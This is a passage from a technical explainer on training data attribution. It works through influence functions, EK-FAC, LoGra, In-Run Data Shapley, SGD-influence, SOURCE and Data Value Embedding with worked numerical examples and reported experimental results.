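2. The gradient of $J$ was zero at $\hat w$, so after a small move it is approximately $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss. Writing $g_z$ for the text's gradient at $\hat w$ gives $H\Delta + \epsilon g_z \approx 0$.
3. Solving for the move gives $\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} g_z$. For removal, this is $\frac{1}{n} H^{-1} g_z$.
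4. The validation loss changes by approximately the dot product of its own gradient $g_v$ with that move.

The resulting score estimates the leave-one-out effect:

$$\mathrm{IF}(z) = \frac{1}{n}\, g_v^\top H^{-1} g_z \approx \mathrm{LOO}(z)$$

Koh and Liang define influence by adding weight instead of removing it, so a helpful text has a negative score in their formula. Here $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, averaged over the whole dataset, while the Hessian in the second-order in-run value describes the curvature of the validation loss.

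The formula extrapolates from a tiny change to a complete removal, which introduces an error even in the simplest case. Suppose a model predicts one number, $w$, for the observations 1, 2, 3 and 10, with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w - z)^2$ for each observation $z$. The best prediction is the mean, 4. The curvature is 1 and the gradient for the last observation is −6, so the estimated shift after removing it is −6/4, or −1.5. The true shift is −2, because the mean of the other three is 2. The estimate is therefore 25 percent too small, but with 1,000 observations it would be 0.1 percent too small.

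### What the inverse Hessian does

Suppose a model has two parameters and 1,000 training texts. The loss on many texts depends on the first parameter, so the training loss curves steeply along it, with a curvature of 4. The loss on few texts depends on the second, so the curvature along it is only 0.2. The validation gradient is $(1, 1)$. Text A has the gradient $(2, 0)$ and text B has $(0, 1)$.

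The plain dot products with the validation gradient are 2 for A and 1 for B. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian divides the first entry by 4 and the second by 0.2, which gives 0.5 for A and 5 for B. Dividing these by the number of texts gives an estimated rise in validation loss of 0.0005 without A and 0.005 without B. Removing A barely moves the first parameter because many other texts depend on it, while removing B moves the second parameter further because little else holds it in place.

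Curvature can also link parameters, and then a score may change sign. Let the Hessian be

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

with a validation gradient of $(1, 0)$ and a training gradient of $(1, 2)$. Their dot product is 1, which suggests a helpful text. But $H^{-1}g_z$ is $(-1, 3)$, and its dot product with the validation gradient is −1. Removing the text raises the second parameter, the remaining texts pull the first one down to compensate, and the validation loss falls.

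Koh and Liang found such reversals in a classifier that distinguished handwritten ones from sevens. Every training image of a seven appeared to help with a test image of a seven when they left out the inverse Hessian, because pixel values are never negative. When they included it, many of those training images were harmful. Images with a high training loss also had more influence in this model, so a few outliers could dominate the ranking.

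### Why neural networks do not fit the derivation

The derivation requires the parameters to minimise the training loss and the loss to curve upward in every direction. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets both conditions. In that setting, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining for the 500 training images with the largest scores.

Neural networks usually meet neither condition. They often have enough parameters to fit the data equally well in many ways, so the loss has zero curvature in some directions, and inverting the Hessian would require dividing by zero. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save computation or avoid overfitting. The gradient of the training loss is then not zero, and the loss may curve downward in some directions. Dividing by the negative curvature in such a direction reverses the sign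 of that direction's contribution to the score.

One repair replaces $H$ with the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$. It keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, but treats those outputs as a linear function of the parameters:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i^\top H_{y,i}\, J_i$$

The matrix $J_i$ describes how the outputs for text $i$ respond to each parameter, and $H_{y,i}$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. For the usual losses, $G$ has no negative curvature, though it can have flat directions.

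Damping deals with the flat directions by adding a positive number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. The score becomes

$$\mathrm{IF}_\lambda(z) = \frac{1}{n}\, g_v^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} g_z$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The choice of $\lambda$ can change the ranking. For texts A and B, with the division by 1,000 left out:

| Damping $\lambda$ | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
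| 0 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Heavy damping makes the differences in curvature negligible, so the ranking becomes the same as ranking by plain dot products, which is what TracIn-CP does with only the final checkpoint. Researchers don't agree on a value for $\lambda$. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for a small image classifier, while later work has used 0.001 or a tenth of the average curvature in each layer.

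With damping, Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual loss changes for that classifier, a network of 2,616 parameters that had not converged. They tested the 100 most influential images by removing each one separately and continuing training from the final parameters for 30,000 steps, so the result gives little evidence about retraining from scratch.

### A response near the final parameters

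Later studies found that influence functions often predicted retraining poorly in neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, separated five reasons for the mismatch:

- The formula describes the minimum nearest to the finished model, while retraining from scratch may end at a different one.
- Damping acts as a penalty on distance from the final parameters, which retraining does not impose.
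- An unconverged model would keep improving with more training, whether or not a text is missing.
- The formula extrapolates from a tiny change in weight to a complete removal.
- The software only approximates the product with the inverse matrix.

They measured each effect by how much it changed the network's outputs, on tasks that ranged from regression to language modelling. The first three effects dominated in the neural networks, while all five were small in logistic regression.

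Bae and colleagues regard these three as differences between two quantities, and the other two as true errors. They define a new target, the proximal Bregman response function, whose value at $\epsilon = 1/n$ is the set of parameters that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i(w, w_T) - \epsilon\,\ell(w, z) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_T \rVert^2$$

The divergence $D_i$ measures how far the predictions on text $i$ have moved from those of the finished model $w_T$. Minimising it amounts to training on the finished model's own predictions instead of the original labels. The middle term raises the loss on $z$ to imitate removing $z$, and the last term keeps the parameters close to $w_T$. At $\epsilon = 0$ the finished model already minimises this objective, even if its original training was incomplete. Differentiating the minimising parameters with respect to $\epsilon$ at that point gives $(G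 + \lambda I)^{-1} g_z$, the same vector as in the damped influence function.

On MNIST, Bae and colleagues removed images at random and compared the estimated changes in test loss with three outcomes. The table lists the Spearman correlation between the estimates and each outcome.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Training on from the final parameters | Response function |
|---|---|---|---|
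| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals per network, the correlations are imprecise, and seed noise may make agreement with retraining look weaker than it is. But the difference between the first and last columns is too large and consistent to be an accident. Most values in the second column are also far below Koh and Liang's 0.86, perhaps partly because they tested only the most influential images, whose removal has larger effects.

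Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the response function rather than the effect of retraining. The high correlations show that the extrapolation and the software work well, but they cannot show that the response function is the right quantity to estimate, because its definition includes the formula's departures from retraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, presents the response function as a way to avoid unrealistic assumptions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) likewise uses it to justify the damped Gauss-Newton formula. Using the response function removes the need for a converged optimum, but the scores predict retraining no better than before.

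Mlodozeniec and colleagues justify influence functions in another way. They prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation when training runs long enough, even if the loss has more than one minimum. Their result is about the distribution of models over random training runs, whereas the response function stays close to one finished model.

### Making the inverse affordable

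GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 15 quadrillion entries, far too many to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoid building it. They approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the validation gradient, then take the dot product of the result with each training gradient. The approximation takes a lot of computation, but it is needed only once per validation text.

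One of their methods, LiSSA, finds this product by repetition. To divide 1 by a curvature of 0.2 without performing a division, it starts with $r = 1$ and repeatedly replaces $r$ with $1 + 0.8r$. The value becomes 1.8, then 2.44, and approaches the answer, 5. LiSSA does this for all directions at once, with a step size small enough for the estimate to converge in the direction with the highest curvature. In the two-parameter model with curvatures of 4 and 0.2, a step size of 0.25 replaces the 0.8 with 0.95 in the flatter direction, and the estimate needs about 90 rounds to come within 1 percent. In large networks, LiSSA often takes thousands of rounds, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient, and it has to start again for every new validation text.

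Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used a faster approximation called EK-FAC. Like the ghost dot-product, it relies on the way a linear layer's weight gradient splits into inputs $a$ and output gradients $b$. EK-FAC builds the curvature matrix in stages:

1. Ignore the curvature that links different layers, which leaves a separate block for each layer.
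2. Treat the inputs and output gradients as statistically independent. The block then factorises into a small matrix $A$, computed from the inputs, and a small matrix $S$, computed from the output gradients. This combination is a Kronecker product.
3. Find the principal directions of $A$ and $S$, which together give the principal directions of the whole block.
4. Measure the curvature along each of those directions from data, and add the damping.

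For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full block has 16 trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ have 17 million between them. The last stage is the eigenvalue correction, the E in EK-FAC. If $A$ has curvatures 2 and 1 and $S$ has 3 and 1, the uncorrected method uses their four products, 6, 2, 3 and 1, as the block's curvatures. EK-FAC keeps the four directions but replaces these products with measured values.

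Grosse and colleagues applied the method to language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, whereas earlier influence function studies had reached about 300 million. They scored only the multilayer perceptron layers, which contain most of the parameters, and left out the attention layers. For the 810-million-parameter model and several smaller networks, EK-FAC agreed with the response function about as well as LiSSA did, with much less computation, and better than plain gradient dot products did. They did not compare the scores with the results of retraining. They also expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations of a model during training, which a measure based on the final parameters cannot represent.

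Even when the inverse takes little computation, the training gradients take a lot. Searching an entire pretraining corpus for one query would require roughly as much computation as pretraining itself. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One scores only the 10,000 sequences that share the most words with the query, as measured by a variant of BM25, but this can discard texts that share an idea with the query but few of its words. The other compresses the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, then compares each training gradient with all of them before discarding it. This let them scan at least 10 million sequences, which is only a fraction of the corpus.

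### Storing compressed gradients

Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, made the training gradients reusable. Their method, LoGra, projects each gradient onto a much smaller number of dimensions, saves the result and computes the curvature in the smaller space. With a projection matrix $P$, the score, apart from the factor of $1/n$, is

$$(P g_v)^\top (P H P^\top)^{-1} (P g_z)$$

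A new query then needs its own gradient and a search through the saved vectors, but no further pass through the training texts.

For a model with 8 billion parameters and about 4,000 projected dimensions, an ordinary projection matrix would take up 128 terabytes. LoGra projects a layer's inputs and output gradients separately before combining them, which reduces the projection matrices to about 1 gigabyte and avoids forming the full gradients.

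Choe and colleagues justify the loss of information by comparing projection with damping. Damping multiplies the contribution of a direction with curvature $c$ by $c/(c+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, text A in the two-parameter example keeps 80 percent of its score and text B only 17 percent. Damping therefore already shrinks the contributions of flat directions, and a projection that keeps only the steep directions removes those contributions entirely. This reasoning applies to projections chosen by curvature, but Choe and colleagues used random projections for their large language models because the curvature-based version had performed relatively poorly on GPT-2. In small retraining tests, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC but more accurate than the other baselines.

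The largest experiment scored one billion tokens of web text for Llama3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. On a single A100 graphics processor, LoGra compared about 79,000 pairs of training and query texts per second, while EK-FAC compared 12. The saved gradients took up 3.5 terabytes. Outliers with very large gradients often got the top scores, so Choe and colleagues normalised each score by the text's estimated influence on itself. Many of the top texts then resembled the query in subject or style, though some, particularly for the smaller Pythia-1.4B, had no visible connection with it.

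### Further training as a standard of comparison

If only the finished model is available, nobody can rerun its training to find out what a text contributed. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, therefore propose measuring the finished model's sensitivity to a text instead. Their standard, which the mainly IBM-based team presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, is to train the finished model a little further with and without the text:

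$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(w_T + \Delta(D \setminus z), v\big) - \ell\big(w_T + \Delta(D), v\big)\right]$$

Here $\Delta(D)$ is the parameter change from further training on the dataset $D$. Subtracting the run on the full dataset removes improvements that would have happened anyway, and averaging over data orders, written $\mathbb{E}$, reduces noise.

Existing methods approximate the effect of further training. If that training is short and the approximation uses only gradients, the result is proportional to the gradient dot product at the final checkpoint. Including curvature gives the damped influence function, plus an extra term when the model has not converged. Most methods drop that term, but Wei and colleagues keep it in their general formula and suggest it could improve future estimates.

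They tested eight methods on six datasets. Four were tables of numerical or categorical data, with small networks as models. The others were CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-9 and SST-2 movie-review sentences with BERT, an older language model. They left out training examples one at a time, 100 for each table and 50 for the images and sentences. They repeated the further training with 100 random seeds. They left out an example by subtracting a small share of its loss from the loss on every batch. They then compared each method's scores with the measured effects using cosine similarity.

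| Method | Agreement with further training |
|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | Among the highest at first, then falling |
| Gradient cosine similarity | Similar pattern, generally lower |
| DataInf, a simplified influence function | Almost the same as the gradient dot product |
| Conjugate gradient and LiSSA, with the Gauss-Newton Hessian | Steady or rising, but below the dot product's peak |
| LiSSA with the full Hessian | Consistently worse than with the Gauss-Newton Hessian |
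| EK-FAC | At least as good as LiSSA on three datasets, worse on three |
| TRAK with one trained model | Poor |

Agreement was much lower on the image and sentence datasets than on the tabular ones. Averaging over more seeds improved agreement on every dataset, with most of the gain coming from the first 10 or 20 seeds. Wei and colleagues also tried leave-one-out retraining from scratch on two of the tabular datasets, and the gradient-based scores were nearly uncorrelated with the effects they measured.

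The dot product does well early on partly because of the test. After one small step of plain gradient descent, the effect of leaving out a text is almost exactly proportional to that dot product. Curvature matters only once the parameters have moved some distance. This may also explain why Grosse and colleagues instead found that EK-FAC beat the dot product, since they optimised the response function until it converged in their small-scale tests. The best method therefore depends on how much further training the test includes, and Wei and colleagues leave open how much is right.

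To check whether further training reveals anything useful, they also gave 20 percent of the tested examples wrong labels. The measured effects separated wrong from correct labels almost perfectly on the movie reviews, with an AUC of 0.995, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On two tabular datasets, the AUCs were 0.76 and 0.63.

### What final-model scoring requires

Influence functions have practical advantages regardless of how well they predict retraining. A developer can choose the query after training, whereas In-Run Data Shapley needs the validation text from the start. The developer doesn't need to save intermediate checkpoints, record the order of the data or modify the training code. Someone outside the company can score texts for a model downloaded from a site such as Hugging Face. The formula can also estimate the effect of adding a text that was never in the training data.

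The calculation still needs the gradient of every candidate text. Choe and colleagues estimate that computing gradients for a large language model's full training set often costs more than $1 million, although saved projections spread that cost over many queries. The calculation also needs the texts, so outsiders who have a model's parameters but not its training data cannot trace an answer to its sources.

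## Why do the two methods score the same example differently?

In-Run Data Shapley and influence functions can score the same example differently even in a simple model without noise. Suppose a model has one parameter $w$, which starts at 0. It has three identical training examples and a validation example, all with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$. Training uses one example per step at a learning rate of 0.5, so every step halves the distance between $w$ and its best value, 1. The validation loss starts at 0.5.

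| Example | Validation loss after its step | In-run value | Rise in final loss without its step | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| Second | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| Third | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.005 |

The in-run values are exact. The second-order formula reproduces them because the loss is quadratic, while the first-order formula gives 0.5, 0.125 and 0.031, each a third too high.

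The first example's in-run value is 16 times the third's, yet the final model depends equally on all three examples. Skipping any one step leaves two halvings, so $w$ ends at 0.75 instead of 0.875, and the loss rises by the same amount whichever step is skipped. The influence function also scores the examples equally, because they are identical and so have the same gradient at the final checkpoint. Its score is well below the true effect because the formula assumes that training converged, but here it stopped after three steps.

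The in-run values add up to 0.492, which is the total fall in the loss. The three leave-one-out effects add up to 0.070, but this sum has no particular meaning. Comparing the sizes of the two methods' scores is therefore uninformative, and it is better to compare how they rank the examples.

### What happens to a missing example's effect

To see why the early example loses its advantage, we can track the difference that omitting it from one update makes to the rest of training. Suppose text $z$ is missing from the batch at step $t$.

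1. Right after that step, the parameters differ from the actual ones by $\eta_t \nabla\ell(w_t, z)$, the move that $z$ would have caused.
2. The next batch now meets slightly different parameters, so its gradient is different too. The change is approximately the Hessian of that batch's training loss, $H_{t+1}$, times the gap.
3. The update therefore multiplies the gap by $I - \eta_{t+1}H_{t+1}$, and every later step multiplies it by another factor of this kind.
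4. At the end of training, the dot product of the remaining gap with the validation gradient estimates the change in the validation loss.

Together these steps give the unrolled formula:

$$\eta_t\, \nabla\ell(w_T, v)^\top \Big[(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\Big]\, \nabla\ell(w_t, z)$$

The formula estimates the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect. In the three-example case, the examples have gradients of −1, −0.5 and −0.25, and each later training step halves an example's effect. Two steps follow the first example, one follows the second, and none follows the third. The earlier examples move the model more, but later training makes up for more of their absence. These differences cancel exactly, so the formula gives all three a score of 0.016. The actual effect of removing any one of them is 0.023. The formula underestimates it because it uses only the slope of the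 validation loss at the final checkpoint, and that loss curves upward.

How fast an effect fades depends on the curvature. The earlier model has curvatures of 4 and 0.2 along its two parameters. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten further steps reduce a gap in the steep direction to 0.6 percent of its size, but leave 82 percent of a gap in the flat direction. When many texts cover the same thing, what the model learned about it from one of them soon stops depending on that text.

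The scores differ in which parts of the formula they keep:

| Score | Validation gradient | Training gradient | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled formula | Final checkpoint | Step that used the text | One factor per later step |
| First-order in-run value | Step that used the text | Step that used the text | Ignored |
| Influence function | Final checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Replaced by the inverse Hessian of the average training loss |

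*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* describes an intermediate method, Hydra (2021), which keeps both gradients of the unrolled formula but sets the curvature to zero, which removes all the factors between them. In the three-example case, Hydra would give scores of 0.063, 0.031 and 0.016 to examples with equal effects. In the paper's experiments, too, an accurate Hessian was important for good attribution.

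### Changing the learning rate

The equal effects in the first table depend on the constant learning rate. With rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for the three steps, the parameter ends at 0.76 and the scores differ.

| Example | Learning rate | In-run value | Rise in final loss without its step | Unrolled formula | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.180 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
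| Second | 0.4 | 0.205 | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.058 | 0.019 |

The final model now depends most on the third example, which has the lowest in-run value. The unrolled formula ranks the examples correctly, though its scores are too low. The influence function still gives all three the same score, as it would for any schedule. Wang, Song and colleagues point to this as a basic limit of final-model scores, which are identical for duplicates wherever they occurred in training.

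For the third example, the in-run value and the leave-one-out effect are the same, because no training follows its step and it is alone in its batch. In a larger batch, these measures can differ even at the last step. In the earlier one-parameter model, the two violin sentences shared a batch. Each had an in-run value of 0.64, but leaving one out would have raised the loss by only 0.56.

### When one text prepares the model for another

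So far the texts have been substitutes for one another. The two methods can disagree more when one text is useful only because of another. For example, a model might have two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0, and be trained with a learning rate of 0.5. The first text introduces some notation and has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(b-1)^2$. The second text is a paper that uses the notation and has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(a-b)^2$. The validation loss is $\frac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, which depends only on $a$.

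Training on the notation text moves $b$ to 0.5 and leaves the validation loss at 0.5. Training on the paper then moves both parameters to 0.25, and the loss falls to 0.281.

| Score | Notation text | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| In-run value | 0 | 0.219 |
| Rise in final loss without the text | 0.219 | 0.219 |
| Unrolled formula | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Influence function | 0.563 | 0 |

In-Run Data Shapley gives the paper all the credit and the influence function gives it none, but the model needs both texts. Without the notation text, $a$ and $b$ are equal when the model trains on the paper, so the paper's gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from it. If the paper is removed instead, $a$ never changes. Retraining-based Data Shapley would split the improvement equally, giving each text 0.109.

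The in-run value of the notation text is zero because the validation loss did not change when the model trained on it. The influence function gives the paper zero because the final model has $a = b$, which fits the paper perfectly, so the paper's gradient is zero. Training stopped far from the minimum at $a = b = 1$, which violates the assumptions behind the influence function, but most neural networks violate them too.

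### SGD-influence: retracing every step

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) introduced both the trajectory-specific effect and the unrolled estimate. It used the name SGD-influence for the difference in parameters between the actual run and the rerun. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the plain update rule with random batches. Later papers, including *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), use the name SGD-influence for the estimate instead.

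Their algorithm scores all the training examples in one backward pass:

1. During training, save the parameters, the learning rate and the list of examples in the batch at every step.
2. After training, compute the validation gradient at the final checkpoint and call it $u$.
3. Go back to the last step. Score each example in its batch by the learning rate times the dot product of $u$ with the example's gradient at that step, divided by the batch size if the update averages over the batch.
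4. Replace $u$ with $u - \eta H u$, using that step's learning rate and Hessian, and continue with the step before.

If an example is used several times during training, In-Run Data Shapley adds up its scores. Software can compute the product $Hu$ without forming the full Hessian, by differentiating a dot product of gradients.

At each step, the vector $u$ holds the slope of the final validation loss with respect to the parameters that step produced, while first-order In-Run Data Shapley uses the slope of the current validation loss. In the three-example case with a constant learning rate, $u$ is −0.031, −0.063 and −0.125 for the first, second and third examples, and the slopes of the current loss are −1, −0.5 and −0.25. Changing the early parameters therefore affected the loss at the time much more than the final loss.

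Hara and colleagues tested the estimate on random samples of 200 training examples from three datasets: census records, newsgroup posts and MNIST digits. They reran training without each example in turn and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two orders are identical. Averaged over 100 samples, the results were:

| Dataset | Logistic regression, unrolled | Logistic regression, influence function | Neural network, unrolled | Neural network, influence function |
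|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| MNIST | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

Unrolling had an advantage here because the test measured exactly the quantity that unrolling estimates. Even so, for neural networks with only two layers of eight units, the agreement was no better than 0.45 on two of the datasets.

The derivation is weakest in step 2, which assumes that gradients change in proportion to the gap. Small errors at each step can build up. Hara and colleagues proved a bound on the error that, for losses with more than one minimum, grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Wang, Song and colleagues later proved a bound that does not grow with the length of the run, but their proof assumes that the curvature falls during training and that longer runs use smaller learning rates. In experiments,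 Deng and colleagues found that the error increased with the learning rate and with the number of steps left after the example. They traced another large error to using formulas for plain gradient descent on models trained with AdamW. Their AdamW-influence corrects this error.

Storage is the other obstacle. One copy of GPT-2 Small's parameters takes about 0.5 gigabytes at ordinary precision, so saving every checkpoint of a 10,000-step run would take about 5 terabytes. In 2024, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* reported that the largest model anyone had used exact unrolling on had 300,000 parameters.

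Hara and colleagues tried retracing only the last epoch of a 20-epoch run. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, removing the examples that this shortcut marked as harmful improved the model about as much as removing those marked by the full calculation. But in the main experiment they removed the examples from only the last epoch, so they could not measure what the shortcut missed in earlier epochs. For a language model that trains for a single epoch, retracing only the last part of that epoch would leave most texts without a score.

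### SOURCE: averaging over stretches of training

SOURCE, the method proposed in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, needs only a few checkpoints. It divides the run into segments, such as the early, middle and late parts, and replaces the steps in each segment with averages. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) restates the main assumption, which is that gradients and curvature are stationary and independent within each segment. This means that their averages stay constant, and an unusual value at one step doesn't help predict the value at the next.

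For a segment of $K$ steps with the average learning rate $\bar\eta$ and average Hessian $\bar H$, the long product of factors becomes a single matrix:

$$S = \exp(-\bar\eta K \bar H)$$

This is the share of an earlier text's effect that survives the segment. A text that the model uses within the segment, at an unknown step, contributes on average

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\left(I - \exp(-\bar\eta K\bar H)\right)\bar H^{-1}\,\bar g_z$$

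where $\bar g_z$ is the text's average gradient over the segment's checkpoints. With three segments, the score is

$$\nabla\ell(w_T, v)^\top \left(S_3 S_2\, r_1 + S_3\, r_2 + r_3\right)$$

Training in the middle and late segments can shrink the early segment's contribution, while the late segment's contribution counts in full. EK-FAC gives the principal directions of the curvature and the curvature along each one, so the software only has to apply an ordinary exponential to the curvature in each direction.

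The formula for $r$ resembles an influence function, and with a single segment it is nearly the same as one. The table shows how much each method multiplies the gradient in directions of different curvature, for a run of 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. All values omit the factor of $1/n$.

| Curvature | Influence function, no damping | SOURCE, one segment | Influence function, damping of 0.1 |
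|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 9.1 |

In the flattest direction, 100 steps are far too few to reach the minimum. The undamped influence function assumes that training reached it, and so gives that direction ten times too much weight. Damping corrects most of the error. The matching amount of damping is $1/(\bar\eta K)$, so shorter runs need more damping. Damping chosen this way reflects the length of the run instead of being an arbitrary value.

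SOURCE does better than an influence function when training has distinct stages. Suppose a developer trains a model on a general corpus and then fine-tunes it on medical records. An influence function on the combined data assumes the final parameters are the best ones for both, but fine-tuning may have made the model worse on the general corpus. With SOURCE, the developer can assign the general texts to the first segment and model how their effects fade during the second.

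The experiments support this account of where influence functions go wrong. On models trained almost to convergence, influence functions predicted the effects of retraining better than TracIn did. On two tasks where training stopped after three epochs, TracIn did better than influence functions, and SOURCE did better than both. SOURCE also performed strongly in tests with two training stages. With six checkpoints, it takes about six times as much computation as an influence function with the same curvature approximation.

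But SOURCE aims to predict a text's average effect over many possible data orders, whereas SGD-influence explains one particular run. SOURCE therefore averages over the steps at which the model might have used the text, and does not need to know the actual step. If the same article appears near the beginning and near the end of a single-epoch run, both copies get the same score unless the developer assigns them to different segments.

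### Data Value Embedding: following texts through pretraining

Wang, Song and colleagues brought the step-by-step calculation to language models with Data Value Embedding (ICLR 2025). A training text's embedding is the unrolled formula without the final validation gradient, so before compression it is a vector with one entry per parameter. The embedding's dot product with the gradient of any new text at the final checkpoint estimates the training text's effect on that new text.

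They approximate each batch's Hessian by multiplying every text's gradient with itself to form a matrix, then adding up the matrices. This allows them to compute the embeddings backwards. For a text $z$ at step $t$, with $g_z$ for its gradient at that step,

$$E(z) = \eta_t\, g_z - \eta_t \sum_{y \text{ later}} (g_y \cdot g_z)\, E(y)$$

The sum runs over all the texts in later batches, and $g_y$ is the gradient of $y$ at its own step. Each text's embedding starts as the parameter change that text caused. The formula then subtracts the embedding of each later text in proportion to how much the two texts' gradients overlap.

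Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and three texts in successive batches all have the gradient $(2, 0)$. The last text's embedding is $(0.2, 0)$. Any two of the gradients have an overlap of 4, so the first entry of the middle text's embedding is $0.2 - 0.1 \times 4 \times 0.2 = 0.12$. Both later embeddings reduce the earliest text's first entry, which leaves 0.072. If the later texts had gradients of $(0, 2)$ instead, the earliest text would have kept its full 0.2. The same mechanism explains the earlier quantum computing example.

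Data Value Embedding stores the combined effect of the later texts in a running matrix, so it doesn't have to compare every pair of texts. It also compresses the gradients with random projections, treats layers as independent and ignores the details of AdamW. In a test on Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, it processed 668 texts per second, while LoGra, the compressed influence function, processed 42. LoGra has to recompute every training gradient at the final checkpoint, but Data Value Embedding reuses gradients saved during training.

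Wang, Song and colleagues checked the scores against training reruns for 100 MNIST images. For a small convolutional network, the Spearman correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.82 when an image was left out of only the last epoch, and 0.68 when it was left out of all ten. In similar tests on a different small network, influence function scores had little or no correlation with the measured effects. They were also the same in both tests, because the final model's gradients contain no information about which epoch an image is missing from.

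### When in pretraining do texts matter most?

Having trained Pythia-410M on 1 percent of the Pile, Wang, Song and colleagues averaged the scores of the texts in each batch for the final model's loss on validation data. They found three phases:

- In a brief period at the start, while the loss fell rapidly, texts had very high scores.
- Through the early and middle parts of training, scores were low.
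- After that, scores rose gradually until the end of the run.

They attribute the first phase to gradients that are large at the beginning and then shrink quickly. Later training erodes the effects of the earliest texts, but enough remains that they still score higher than many later texts. Texts in the low phase have ordinary gradients, and a lot of training still follows them. Towards the end, less training follows each text, so more of its effect survives. GPT-2 showed the same pattern when trained from scratch on the Pile or on WikiText-103. The late rise disappeared when they continued training an already pretrained GPT-2 on the Pile.

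The curve overstates the effect of leaving out a text at either end of the run, because Wang, Song and colleagues divided each batch's scores by its learning rate. The scores therefore measure effect per unit of learning rate. The rate rose for the first 2,000 steps and then declined, so both early and late batches had low rates. If the rise was linear, the rate at step 20 was 1 percent of its peak, and the division made that batch's score 100 times larger relative to a batch at the peak.

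A separate experiment gives some support to the idea that the start and end of training both matter. At each step, the experimenters drew twice as many texts as they needed and trained on the half whose gradients best matched that of a validation batch. Selecting texts this way only before step 2,000 and after step 20,000 gave 96 percent of the improvement from selecting them throughout training. This result shows when selection helps, which is related to how much a single text influences the model but isn't the same.

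In-run values shrank towards zero during pretraining, with no such late rise. They divide up the fall in validation loss at each step. The loss falls quickly at first and slowly later, so a text used near the end gets a small value. In-run values also include the learning rate, which makes the late values smaller still. The final model may nevertheless depend more on a late text than on one from the middle of the run, because little training remains to overwrite its effect.

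During the low phase, even an exact copy of the test text can score below a different text. Wang, Song and colleagues trained GPT-2 on WikiText-103 for three epochs and used one of the training texts, about a military video game, as the test text. After the first epoch, a text on the history of war scored higher than the test text's own copy in the training data. After the second and third epochs, the copy scored highest.

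### Which question does each score answer?

In-Run Data Shapley measures how much a text helped when the model trained on it. It cannot predict what would happen without the text, as the three identical examples show.

SGD-influence and Data Value Embedding estimate how this particular final model would differ if a document had been left out of its training batch. An investigator needs this estimate to judge whether a deployed model depends on the document. SOURCE estimates the average of that effect over possible data orders, and averaging its scores over several runs also accounts for different initial parameters. This average is more useful to a developer deciding whether to include the document in the next model.

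Under the assumptions used to derive the influence function, the questions about the particular run and the average run have the same answer, but neural networks seldom meet those assumptions. Wang, Song and colleagues show that the influence function approximates the unrolled score averaged over every step at which the text might have appeared, provided that the parameters, curvature and learning rate hardly change during training. It therefore fits the question about the average run best, but pretraining does not meet these conditions.

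## Are final-model influence scores noisier?

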